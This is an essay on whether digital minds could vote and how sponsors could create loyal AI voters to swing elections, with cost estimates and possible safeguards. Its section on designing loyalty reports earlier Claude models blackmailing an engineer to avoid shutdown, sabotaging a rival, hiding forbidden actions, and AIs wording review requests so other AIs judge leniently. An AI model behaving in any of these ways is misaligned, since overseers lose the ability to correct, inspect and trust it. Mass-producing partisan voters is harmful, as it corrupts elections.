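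In *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013), Joseph Carens argues that people become members of a society by living in it, because they build relationships, work and raise children there. The longer they stay, the stronger their claim to full rights. He would use length of residence instead of tests of language or loyalty, partly because officials cannot fairly judge the depth of someone's ties. Children who grow up in a country have an especially strong claim. Carens extends part of this reasoning to people who came unlawfully, since they form the same kinds of ties.

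In *Who should be granted electoral rights at the state level?*, Duarte (2018) goes further and argues for separating the national vote from citizenship. Some residents do not naturalize because they would have to take on a national identity they do not want. She argues that requiring them to do so before they can vote puts coercive pressure on them and conflicts with a liberal state's respect for pluralism. In her view, the vote should depend on domicile, the place a person officially registers as a permanent home.

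The argument is persuasive for the residents of Narva, but Duarte's remedy has the same weakness as the Kansas rules of 1855, which relied on a newcomer's intention to stay. Letting people choose their own domicile encourages organized groups to choose the same one. A minimum period of residence would reduce that risk while keeping her central idea.

Carens writes mainly about countries that control their own borders, where voters can elect a government that admits fewer people. Earlier inhabitants under occupation or colonial rule cannot do this, which is the best reason for treating their case differently. Another government's decision has taken away some of their control over their schools, language and land. Their descendants may inherit this loss, while the settlers' descendants continue to benefit.

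But a rule based on descent is hard to justify as self-government by the people who live in a country when it gives absent people a vote and excludes residents. Under Estonia's 1992 law, someone born in Canada to a pre-war Estonian citizen could claim citizenship even if they never visited Estonia. Someone born in Narva to Soviet-era settlers could not, even though they had to live with parliament's decisions.

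### How long should a settler wait?

In *Nations, States, and Territory* (2011), Anna Stilz bases the right to live in a place on the plans and relationships people build there, provided they formed their connection to the place without serious wrongdoing. An adult who takes over a refugee's house may not meet this condition, because he may share the blame for driving the owner out. His daughter, born in the house, does meet it because she had no choice, and expelling her would destroy her life to correct something other people did.

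The Soviet settlers in Estonia were often between these cases. Järve and Poleshchuk describe them as essentially internal migrants whom many Estonians saw as colonists. A welder who moved from Pskov to Narva in 1965 needed no visa and may have thought he was taking a job in his own country. Having benefited from an occupation he didn't plan is a poor reason to remove him and a weak reason to deny him a vote thirty years later.

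People who have a right to stay in a territory do not necessarily have a right to vote on everything there. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted longer residence requirements for voting in New Caledonia's referendums because the people excluded could still vote in municipal and national elections. This division is sensible, since even recent settlers have a strong claim to vote for a council that sets their bus fares and school hours. But a referendum on independence may happen only once and be impossible to reverse. If recent settlers can decide it, the state that sent them can gain permanent control of the territory.

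The main problem with letting rights grow over time is that it rewards governments that stall. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that a change in circumstances can make just an arrangement that began with a wrong. On that view, Morocco strengthens the settlers' case every year it puts off a referendum in Western Sahara. Permanently excluding settlers and their descendants from the vote would remove that reward, but it would also punish people born decades after the Green March.

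A cut-off date that both sides accept early can reduce this problem. It stops later arrivals from affecting one vote but lets them gain other rights over time. Without a deadline for the vote, the cut-off gradually becomes a permanent exclusion. For ordinary elections, a wait of about five years, as in Åland, is long enough to frustrate most schemes to win the next one. A twenty-year wait is much harder to defend, as is using the parents' arrival date to exclude a child who has grown up in the territory.

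## Would making digital voters work like importing human ones?

Making digital voters would work only partly like importing human ones. If digital minds could vote, whoever paid to create them would still gain most by placing them where contests were close, and someone would still have to add them to the electoral roll. But the supply of voters would be very different. Free-state organizers in Kansas had to find farmers willing to move, and Hungary could naturalize only as many ethnic Hungarians as wanted a passport. Anyone with the right software and enough compute could copy a digital mind without waiting for volunteers.

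### The argument about voting-clones

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population might in several centuries. Software is easy to copy, and owners could keep adding hardware for as long as the minds' work paid for it.

If each of these minds had an equal vote, a rich sponsor could buy an election. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could duplicate themselves exactly, as digital minds could from the start. They expect that countries would change their constitutions, because otherwise elections would go to whoever was willing and able to pay for the most "voting-clones".

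Digital minds could also take control without a sponsor. Once they were a large majority, democratic principles would entitle them to govern, and so to set welfare payments and property law. Their interests could conflict with humans' interests. For example, if humans and a fast-growing digital population shared a basic income equally, each payment might fall below what a human needs to survive but still be enough for a mind that needs only hardware and electricity. This route to power would resemble the arrival of the plantation Tamils in Ceylon more than the Westminster plan, since employers would have created the digital minds to work and the effect on elections would come later.

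A digital majority might not vote as a bloc. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Minds that varied so much might form rival parties, some of which might need human votes to win.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that "reliably support any cause", a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Their conclusion is about loyal voters in particular, so it depends on how well a maker can control what a mind wants.

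Officials would also have to decide how many voters an AI system counts as. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that "one person, one vote" assumes people whom officials can easily tell apart and count. They see no clear answer to how many votes an AI system should have, since it might split into thousands of identical copies and later merge them. A system that split into 10,000 copies on the morning of an election and merged them that night would look much like one of New York's "repeaters" voting under 10,000 names, unless the law treated each copy as a separate person.

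### Who would give them the vote?

Copying digital minds would accomplish only arrival, the first of the six steps by which newcomers change an election result. A legislature or a court would still have to give digital minds a legal status that included the vote, and officials would have to enrol them.

Some politicians are trying to rule this out. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood. Various political and civil organizations have also endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which opposes both granting AI systems personhood and designing systems that would deserve it.

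There are serious arguments on the other side. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an AI called Emma whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Laws and economic rules govern her life, but she cannot vote, own property or choose to make a contract. They argue that she would appear to have much the same interest in political participation as a human.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI is conscious. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they hold that a person needs a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. They think today's systems lack these capacities and will acquire them only if developers deliberately build them in. In their view, a system with both capacities would be entitled to political rights, but they doubt that those rights should take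 the same form as a human's.

These criteria would exclude many of the voters a sponsor would most want. Rawls's capacities belong to someone who uses them over a whole life, so a copy that exists for an afternoon has a weak claim to them. So does a mind whose maker has left it unable to reconsider its party loyalty. A government could still ignore these criteria, as Bahrain reportedly ignored its own ten-year wait for citizenship.

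Much would depend on whether a state granted the vote case by case or by a general rule. A government that admitted digital minds individually would have as much control as Bahrain's king. If a law gave the vote to every digital mind that met certain criteria, the result would be closer to the race to settle Kansas, because anyone who could afford the compute, including the government's opponents, could produce more voters.

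Human voters would have the best chance of stopping such a law before it passed, while they were still the whole electorate. After that, a government with cheap and perfectly loyal digital voters could offset each human who switched to the opposition in protest by adding two more copies.

### What would it cost to win?

In the earlier example, the government has 45 per cent of an electorate of 100,000 and trails by 10,000 votes. With human newcomers who had a turnout of 80 per cent and a loyalty rate of 0.9, it needed more than 15,625 people to win. If every digital newcomer votes for the government, turnout and the loyalty rate are both 1. Each newcomer then improves the margin by a full vote, so the government needs only 10,001 to win by 55,001 votes to 55,000.

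Perfect turnout and loyalty therefore reduce the number of newcomers by only about a third. The price of each one could matter far more. If *p* is the cost of creating one digital mind and keeping it running until it has voted, the government pays

10,001 × *p*.

Nobody knows what *p*, the price of a mind, would be. At an invented price of $10, the election would cost about $100,000, which most national parties could afford. At $1,000 it would cost about $10 million, and at $100,000 about $1 billion. In the version with ten districts, the government needs to win two seats that it lost by 400 votes each. Adding 401 perfect voters to each district would be enough, so the cost would fall to 802 × *p*.

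Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a digital mind will cost much less to support than a human. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critic replies that they give little argument for this beyond the likely fall in hardware prices. The objection is fair, because a mind complex enough to qualify for a vote might need a great deal of computing, and a fall in hardware prices is not evidence of how much.

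There is better reason to expect *p* to fall over time. Human settlers become more expensive as a country grows richer, as McNamee argued, whereas the price of a given amount of computing has dropped enormously. *p* also includes a share of the cost of designing the first mind, which the sponsor pays only once, so copies made for a second election would be cheaper. The sponsor could also reuse the old copies if they were still on the roll. Pausing them between elections would save on running costs and prevent their views from changing in the meantime.

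Digital minds might also earn money. If a mind's work covered the cost of running it, *p* would be zero or less, and a company that made a million digital workers for commercial reasons would also create a million potential voters at no extra cost. Outsiders could find it very hard to tell a scheme to win elections from ordinary business.

Being able to create voters cheaply would not help the government if its opponents could do the same. Under a general rule on voting rights, the opposition could respond with 10,000 copies of its own, and the government would have to match them and still make up the original gap. The side with more money or better access to compute would have the advantage. The race in Kansas was limited by how many people wanted to live there, but a race to add digital voters might continue until one side ran out of hardware.

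### Comparing human and digital newcomers

The table assumes that digital minds can vote. The last column gives a judgment on how far the human cases are a guide.

| Feature | Human newcomers | Digital newcomers | Does the record transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Depends on people willing to move or apply | Depends on compute | No |
| Cost per voter | Housing, land, jobs or subsidies | Unknown, and could be less than zero if the minds earn their keep | No |
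| Speed | Weeks to issue papers, years to settle a region | Copying could be very fast, but enrolment might not be | In part |
| Loyalty | Varies widely and can reverse | The maker can try to design it | In part |
| Placement | A few voters can decide a close district | The same, if the sponsor can choose an address | Yes |
| Secrecy | Large additions leave traces on the roll | The minds are easier to hide, but their names on the roll are not | In part |
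| Dependence | Jobs, homes and passports can tie voters to a sponsor | The sponsor may control whether they exist | Yes, with more force |
| Who can act | Mostly states, sometimes private groups | States, firms and the minds themselves | In part |

Fourteen rounds of doubling would turn one mind into 16,384, more than the government in the example needs. If the hardware already existed and was running other software, a sponsor could switch it to the copies almost at once. Registration could take longer. Even New York's judges, who hardly examined anyone, needed weeks to produce their certificates. An honest office that interviewed each digital applicant would be the slowest part of the process, but an automated one might enrol them as fast as they appeared.

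Placing digital voters in a chosen district would depend on how the law defined where a digital mind lives. It might use the site of the mind's hardware, its owner's address or the place where it does its work. If residence depended on the hardware, a sponsor could move voters to a marginal district by sending a file to another data centre. Brazilian and Japanese towns have already had trouble with outsiders on their electoral rolls. Officials would find it harder to check the residence of a digital mind than of a person, because it would have no home to visit and could run in several places in one day.

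A sponsor could hide digital minds on private computers more easily than a government could hide new housing estates, but the minds would have to appear on the electoral roll to vote. Ten thousand new names in an electorate of 100,000 would be obvious, although 401 in one district might not be. The scheme might also leave better evidence of its purpose than usual, because a sponsor that trained minds to favour a party would probably need documents, instructions and tests that showed what it wanted. An investigator who obtained them would have evidence as explicit as Westminster's internal papers.

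The secret ballot would protect digital voters less than it protects humans. A sponsor with access to a digital mind's memory could look up how it had voted. Without access, the sponsor could show an identical copy the same campaign material and ask how it would vote. Bostrom and Shulman observe that large numbers of identical copies would provide plenty of data for predicting each one's behavior.

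Digital voters could also depend on their sponsor much more than any human voters do. A sponsor that owned the hardware could slow a mind down, alter it or delete it, and Shulman and Bostrom note that an owner could immediately replace a deleted mind with a copy of the latest version. The sponsor could remove dissenters before an election and, if the rules allowed, register their replacements to vote. But a state that gave digital minds the vote might well protect them from deletion too. If they could also earn money and rent compute elsewhere, they might become as independent of their sponsor as Soviet-born Israelis were of Likud.

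Private groups can also try to change an electorate, as the emigrant company did in Kansas. That company could only encourage people to move, whereas a firm with its own data centres could make the voters itself. A foreign government might do the same through a local company. Digital minds could also choose to copy themselves to support a cause they believed in.

Most firms would have commercial reasons not to make digital voters partisan. In Bradley and Saad's example, the company that makes Emma stops her from developing or expressing political views to avoid angering users. But the company could use the same control to make her partisan if it came to care more about the result of an election than about keeping its users happy.

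### Can a sponsor design loyalty?

A maker of digital minds could try to set their loyalty rate instead of guessing it. Bostrom and Shulman expect that engineers will eventually be able to build and inspect an AI's motives well enough to produce very faithful agents. The studies below give some indication of how hard that is, but the evidence is indirect because they concern honesty and harmful behaviour, not party politics, and involve AI systems that may not be minds in the relevant sense.

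*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a fault in Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In invented scenarios, earlier versions had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival system's work. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

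After this narrow training on cases similar to the tests, a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than models trained more broadly. If a sponsor trained its digital voters just as narrowly, they might choose the right party in every rehearsal but vote differently after a scandal, a new candidate or a party split that the rehearsals hadn't covered.

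Kutasov and colleagues got better results from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a human facing an ethical dilemma. The improvement carried over to tests that looked different from the training. They conclude that it works well to teach a model why some actions are better, particularly alongside examples of good conduct. This may be a problem for a party, because a digital voter that supports it for reasons can notice when those reasons no longer apply. If the party promised low taxes and then raised them, a voter trained to value low taxes might stop supporting it.

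Small details also had large effects. When the team skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of bad behaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. An earlier Claude model behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that training had tied some of its good conduct to one character. A digital voter might likewise be loyal in one role and less loyal in another.

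Later training may change a digital mind again. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model extra documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through its training. The effects of the bad examples tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and neither kind of document made much difference in realistic tests. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further training. The two teams used different documents and models, so both results may be right. A sponsor would still have to check its voters' loyalty after each upgrade.

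Checking may be getting harder. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers who rely on reading that reasoning may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team is responding with methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. If these work well, a sponsor could use them to look for disloyalty.

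Using AI to inspect other AI can be unreliable. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that asked other AIs to review their work but worded the instructions in ways that made the reviews less critical. It tentatively suggests that the systems had learned a general habit of playing down problems. No developer would want that habit, and a sponsor could likewise end up with voters with political habits it did not intend.

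But there is also good evidence in the sponsor's favor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems search for ways to reduce ten known faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten, and also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The approach depends on measuring the fault, and a sponsor could easily measure loyalty at the polls by running thousands of mock elections with different candidates and crises.

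Voting as a sponsor wants is a much narrower task than behaving well in general. The sponsor needs each digital mind to make one choice on one day, and may be able to train it shortly beforehand. In a single election with familiar parties, digital voters could plausibly be more loyal than any human precedent except Hungary's postal voters. Their loyalty over several elections is much less certain. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models fairly well aligned with human intentions but remains very worried about future ones. More capable minds might have a better claim to the vote, but they could also be harder to keep loyal.

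Many Soviet-born Israelis changed sides within a single four-year term, and digital voters could experience far more time in which to abandon their sponsor. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds with enough hardware might think thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience four thousand years between elections held four years apart.

Designed loyalty could also protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility of creating a digital majority that wants to preserve human rights and property. They see an ethical objection to engineering minds to agree, but point out that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. But a political party could use the same method to create its own supporters, and defend doing so with the same argument.

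### Copies that make the same mistake

A loyalty rate of 0.9 can mean different things for humans and for copies. Suppose the government that trails by 10,000 votes adds 15,000 newcomers, who all vote and each have a 90 per cent chance of supporting it. If they decide independently, about 13,500 vote for the government and 1,500 against, and it wins by about 2,000 votes. Chance would rarely move that margin by more than 200 votes.

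Now suppose the newcomers are identical copies that all vote the same way. The government has a 90 per cent chance of getting all 15,000 votes and winning by 5,000, and a 10 per cent chance that every copy votes against it and it loses by 25,000. Doubling the number of copies would leave the chance of defeat at 10 per cent and increase the losing margin to 40,000.

Copies might fail together because they share the same training, and therefore the same flaws. A speech or piece of news that changed one copy's mind could change the minds of all of them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with an exact copy of a mind could experiment on it to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack and then use it on the whole "copy clan". A rival party that obtained one copy could test arguments on it until one made it switch sides, then present that argument to the others.

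Human settlers are less alike than copied digital voters would be. They arrive with different families and memories, find different jobs and talk to different neighbours. That may help explain why the settlers in Northern Cyprus did not vote as a bloc. Shared experience can still shift a group's vote, as it did among Soviet-born Israelis, but some members usually vote differently.

Real copies would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Copies that worked in different places would learn different things, and even two new copies can answer the same question differently, because current language models choose their words partly at random. The longer the copies lived apart, the more they might come to vote like a human community. A cautious sponsor could start with several designs so that one flaw did not affect them all. It would then have to make each design loyal and test it separately,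 which would raise the cost per mind and lose some of the advantage of copying.

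## Which safeguards would carry over to digital minds?

Bostrom and Shulman present a choice between changing the rule of one person, one vote and regulating the creation of loyal minds, and the possible safeguards can usefully be sorted the same way. Every rule that has protected human electorates has a digital counterpart that limits either the creation of digital minds or their voting.

| Rule for humans | Digital counterpart | What it limits |
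|---|---|---|
| Limits on migration | A licence to create a mind | Creation |
| Residence before voting | A waiting time before a new mind can vote | The vote |
| A frozen roll | A cut-off date, after which newly created minds get no vote | The vote |
| Denaturalization | Taking away a mind's vote, or deleting the mind | The vote, and sometimes the mind's existence |

Regulating the creation of digital minds would keep votes equal but restrict who may come into existence. Changing how votes are allocated would avoid that restriction, but some minds would have less political power than others. This would happen under Shulman and Bostrom's proposal that a creator might share one vote with its copies.

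### Licences to create minds

Limits on migration tend to fail when the government that should enforce them wants the newcomers. Morocco moved settlers into Western Sahara despite the Geneva Convention, and Bahrain's king could waive most of the conditions for citizenship. A licensing office for digital minds would have the same weakness if the ruling party controlled it, so rival parties would need seats on its board.

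Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on creating digital minds with a thought experiment. Suppose people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. Some would produce huge numbers of children they could not support, and unless the law restricted them, any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. If we would accept such rules for humans who had this ability, they argue, we may be able to accept them for digital minds.

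Bonds and quotas would affect elections differently. In the earlier example, a government needs 10,001 perfectly loyal digital voters to overcome a gap of 10,000 votes. A bond of $5,000 per mind would tie up about $50 million, which would stop a small party but not a large company. A quota of 1,000 new minds a year would delay the government until the eleventh year, even if it got every permit. But employers who wanted digital workers would press for a bigger quota, and each extra worker would be a potential voter. A country that wanted the workers would probably limit their right to vote instead of their number.

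Licences would also be hard to enforce, because people could run minds on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor any privately owned hardware capable of housing a mind. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that has full access, reports any crime and then discards its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check it. They concede that cryptography might still make some things easier to hide. Hidden minds matter less for elections, because a mind would have to reveal itself to register. A rule barring unlicensed minds from the electoral roll could therefore work without a search of every computer, though it would not help minds that someone was mistreating in secret.

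A licence could also set conditions on a mind's design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes minimum standards for the kinds of digital mind people may create, and argues that such rules should not depend on agreement about which systems are conscious. One standard might forbid training a mind to support a party whatever the party does. Inspectors would have to distinguish such training from teaching ordinary political values, and a government might find violations only among digital minds that support its opponents.

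### A waiting time before voting

Åland's five-year wait deters a government that has to win the next election. A sponsor of digital minds that never faces an election, such as a company, could get round a similar wait by creating them early. The first batch would have no vote for five years, but if the sponsor made another batch every year, a new batch would qualify every year after that.

The cost of the wait depends on what the minds do in the meantime. Let *c* be the cost of creating a mind, *r* the cost of running it for a year and *W* the length of the wait in years. If the law requires the mind to run throughout, each voter costs

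*c* + *rW*.

At invented prices of $10 to create a mind and $200 a year to run it, a five-year wait raises the cost per voter to $1,010, so 10,001 voters cost about $10.1 million. If the sponsor can store the minds as files and wake them on polling day, the total falls to just over $100,000. If the minds earn enough to pay for their own running, the sponsor's running cost, *r*, is zero and the wait adds no cost.

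The law would also have to specify whether the waiting period is measured in calendar time or in time as the mind experiences it. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* describes legal persons whose minds work about ten million times faster than a human brain. Measured in experienced time, a mind that fast would complete a five-year wait in about 16 seconds. Even at a thousand times human speed, the wait would take less than two days. Using calendar time closes this loophole but makes the rule much harsher, because a fast mind could spend thousands of years of its own time under laws it had no say in.

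A waiting period would be useless if copies inherited the time a mind had already waited, because an owner could make 10,000 copies of an eligible mind on the eve of an election. Each copy would therefore have to start its own wait. But software also moves between computers by copying, and Bostrom and Shulman believe a mind can survive such a transfer. If the wait restarted at every move, a mind would lose its vote whenever its owner replaced a server. A register could allow only one running copy at a time to hold a mind's place on the roll, although identical copies might both claim it.

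A public register would also show opponents how many minds were waiting. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre 2026) recommends registering AI systems for another reason, to prevent people from using them as a shield against legal liability. If 20,000 names appeared on the register in one month, existing voters would have five years to find out who had paid for them and to change the law. That warning may be the main benefit of a waiting period if a sponsor is willing to wait.

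### A cut-off date

New Caledonia's restricted rolls kept most later arrivals out of the independence referendums, but the share of voters they excluded grew over two decades. With digital minds, that share could grow much faster. If 1,000 minds existed a year after the cut-off and their number then doubled annually, they would outnumber an electorate of 100,000 within eight years of the cut-off.

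A cut-off date suits a single decision that would be hard to reverse, such as a referendum on whether digital minds should have the vote. The date would have to fall before the government announced it, or sponsors would rush to create minds in time. Officials would also need proof of when each mind began. In Western Sahara, officials relied on elders' memories where papers were missing. A digital mind's file has a date, but its maker could change it in seconds. An entry made at the time by an independent registry would be much better evidence, so a country would have to set up the registry years before it used a cut-off.

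### Taking votes away

If officials discovered an illegal scheme after the minds had registered, they would have to decide which names to remove. This was difficult in New York and Sabah because a genuine office had issued the disputed papers. Identical copies would be even harder to sort, since a licensed mind and its unlicensed copy might answer every question the same way.

Deleting the copies would remove the voters as well as their votes. Bradley and Saad object in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that keeping backups reduces the risk of wrongful destruction only by multiplying wrongful creation, and they see no reasonable rule for when to make one. Bostrom and Shulman are more hopeful about storage in the related case of early AI systems. They suggest preserving copies so that people can compensate these systems for safety restrictions once the danger has passed. For a ruler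 like Bahrain's, a power to delete voters would be more dangerous than denaturalization, because a court that can restore a name to the roll cannot restore a mind if no copy survives.

Punishing whoever creates the minds is safer. Bostrom and Shulman note that threats of personal punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, so the law may have to penalize their creators instead. The courts took this approach in the Westminster case, where Porter and her deputy were held liable for the money and the people who had bought the flats kept their votes. But the final judgment came eleven years after the 1990 election. To protect the result, a court would have to suspend the disputed votes before polling day and leave the minds running while it decided who was responsible.

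### Can equal minds have unequal votes?

These restrictions seem to conflict with Bostrom and Shulman's own principle of ontogeny non-discrimination. It holds that a being's origin has no bearing on its moral status, so two minds that function alike and have the same conscious experience count equally, regardless of who made them or why. A licensed digital mind and an identical copy made illegally by a political party would therefore have equal moral status. Yet Bostrom and Shulman also write that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

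Bostrom and Shulman argue that two minds can have equal moral status and still be treated differently. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose the younger, who has more to gain, without thinking that the older one matters less. Illegally made copies of a digital mind could likewise be treated differently for practical reasons. If such copies have little political power, people have less reason to make them, and the damage is smaller if they do. Bostrom and Shulman compare other limits on AI systems' freedoms to campaign finance laws, which may restrict a billionaire's freedom of speech.

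But the copy broke no law, and it did not choose how it was made, much as a settler's child does not choose where to be born. If it and its copies could never vote, the country would acquire a permanent class of residents who were excluded because of how someone had made them. Bostrom and Shulman say the most critical function of their principles is to prevent digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". A limit that produced such a caste would be unacceptable by their standard.

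Deterrence is a good reason to exclude digital minds only if somebody would create them to win votes, and few such minds will exist if the rule works. A company that needs a million digital workers will make them whether or not they can vote, so excluding them deters nobody, and their number will grow with the economy. Excluding them needs a different justification, such as the danger that they would outvote humans, and that danger might never pass. Bostrom and Shulman allow that their principles may need limits to keep the social framework politically feasible and broadly acceptable. This is a weaker justification, because voters have often found it acceptable to exclude people. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that arguments for human privilege may resemble doctrines once used to justify racial oppression.

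Deterrence also does not require lifelong exclusion. A party that breaks the law to win an election in 2030 gains little from votes cast in 2045. Shulman and Bostrom's own test, whether we would accept the same rule for humans, supports this conclusion. If people could make adult duplicates of themselves, many voters would probably agree that an illegal duplicate should wait before voting, but far fewer would agree to bar him for life.

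Other protections would be a poor substitute. Bradley and Saad consider giving Emma, their imaginary human-like AI, a welfare officer inside the company that made her. They think she may well need one, but that it would be far from enough because laws and institutions outside the company also govern her life. The company also could not ensure that her copies had representation in every country where they worked.

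A maker might try to avoid the problem by creating minds that do not want to vote. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that is designed to want to plunge into the Sun and joyfully endorses its mission. Bradley and Saad reply that even if such a mind's values could justify its treatment at first, the justification would be fragile. The mind should be free to reflect on its values, and if it came to want a vote, its earlier contentment would no longer excuse denying it one. Bostrom and Shulman also distrust engineered consent, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

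Limits on creating digital minds leave no existing mind without a vote, which makes them easier to defend in that respect. For minds that already exist, a long wait for the vote with a definite end is much easier to justify than permanent exclusion.

### The law in 2026

No country lets AI systems vote. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that AI systems have no legal rights of their own in the United States, and that four of the twelve states that have considered excluding AI from legal personhood have done so. Idaho acted in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's adds plants and weather (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*). Tennessee's bill, which passed the state senate by 26 votes to 6, excludes software, computer hardware and "any type of machine"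 from the definition of "person" (AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026*).

Other proposals have stalled or are just beginning:

- **Ohio.** The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. It had not left its House committee by March 2026, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state was unlikely to adopt AI rules this year.
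- **Oklahoma.** The state's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it did not become law. Its sponsor hopes to revive some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).
- **Kentucky.** A Democratic legislator, Adrielle Camuel, announced a bill in September, which James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, says would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

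*can ai be conscious in ohio* lists the chief motives for these bills as religious belief, human accountability for harm and child safety, so elections were not the main reason. The sponsor of Ohio's bill argued that only humans are made in God's image, and that a talking donkey would still not be human. On his reasoning, no ability or experience could change an AI system's status, which is nearly the opposite of Bostrom and Shulman's view.

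AI Frontiers expects laws against AI personhood to have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. The laws mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood. They would be a weak defence against a government that wanted digital voters, since a legislature can normally repeal an ordinary statute by a simple majority. A constitutional ban would be harder to repeal.

A state can also recognize a legal person without giving it a vote, as it does with companies. *personhood for digital minds is good* proposes giving digital minds the right to trade and making them liable for harm now, and deciding later whether they can vote. AI Frontiers warns that one company could create very large numbers of digital voters, and suggests that banning only AI voting would address that danger more precisely than banning AI personhood.

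Hoel and Aguirre think almost any right would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They cite Delaware, which is exploring a form of company run entirely by an AI agent. Companies have long owned property without gaining the vote, which is evidence that property rights do not automatically lead to voting rights. But a digital mind that owned property could pay for political campaigns, or for the hardware to run its own copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is a case for property and contract rights, but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier. Banning digital minds from voting would keep them off the electoral roll but would not limit their other sources of power.

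None of the state bans has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. It proposes that such laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review. A fixed expiry date would matter most if the excluded systems turned out to have interests of their own, because they would have no votes to make a legislature reconsider.
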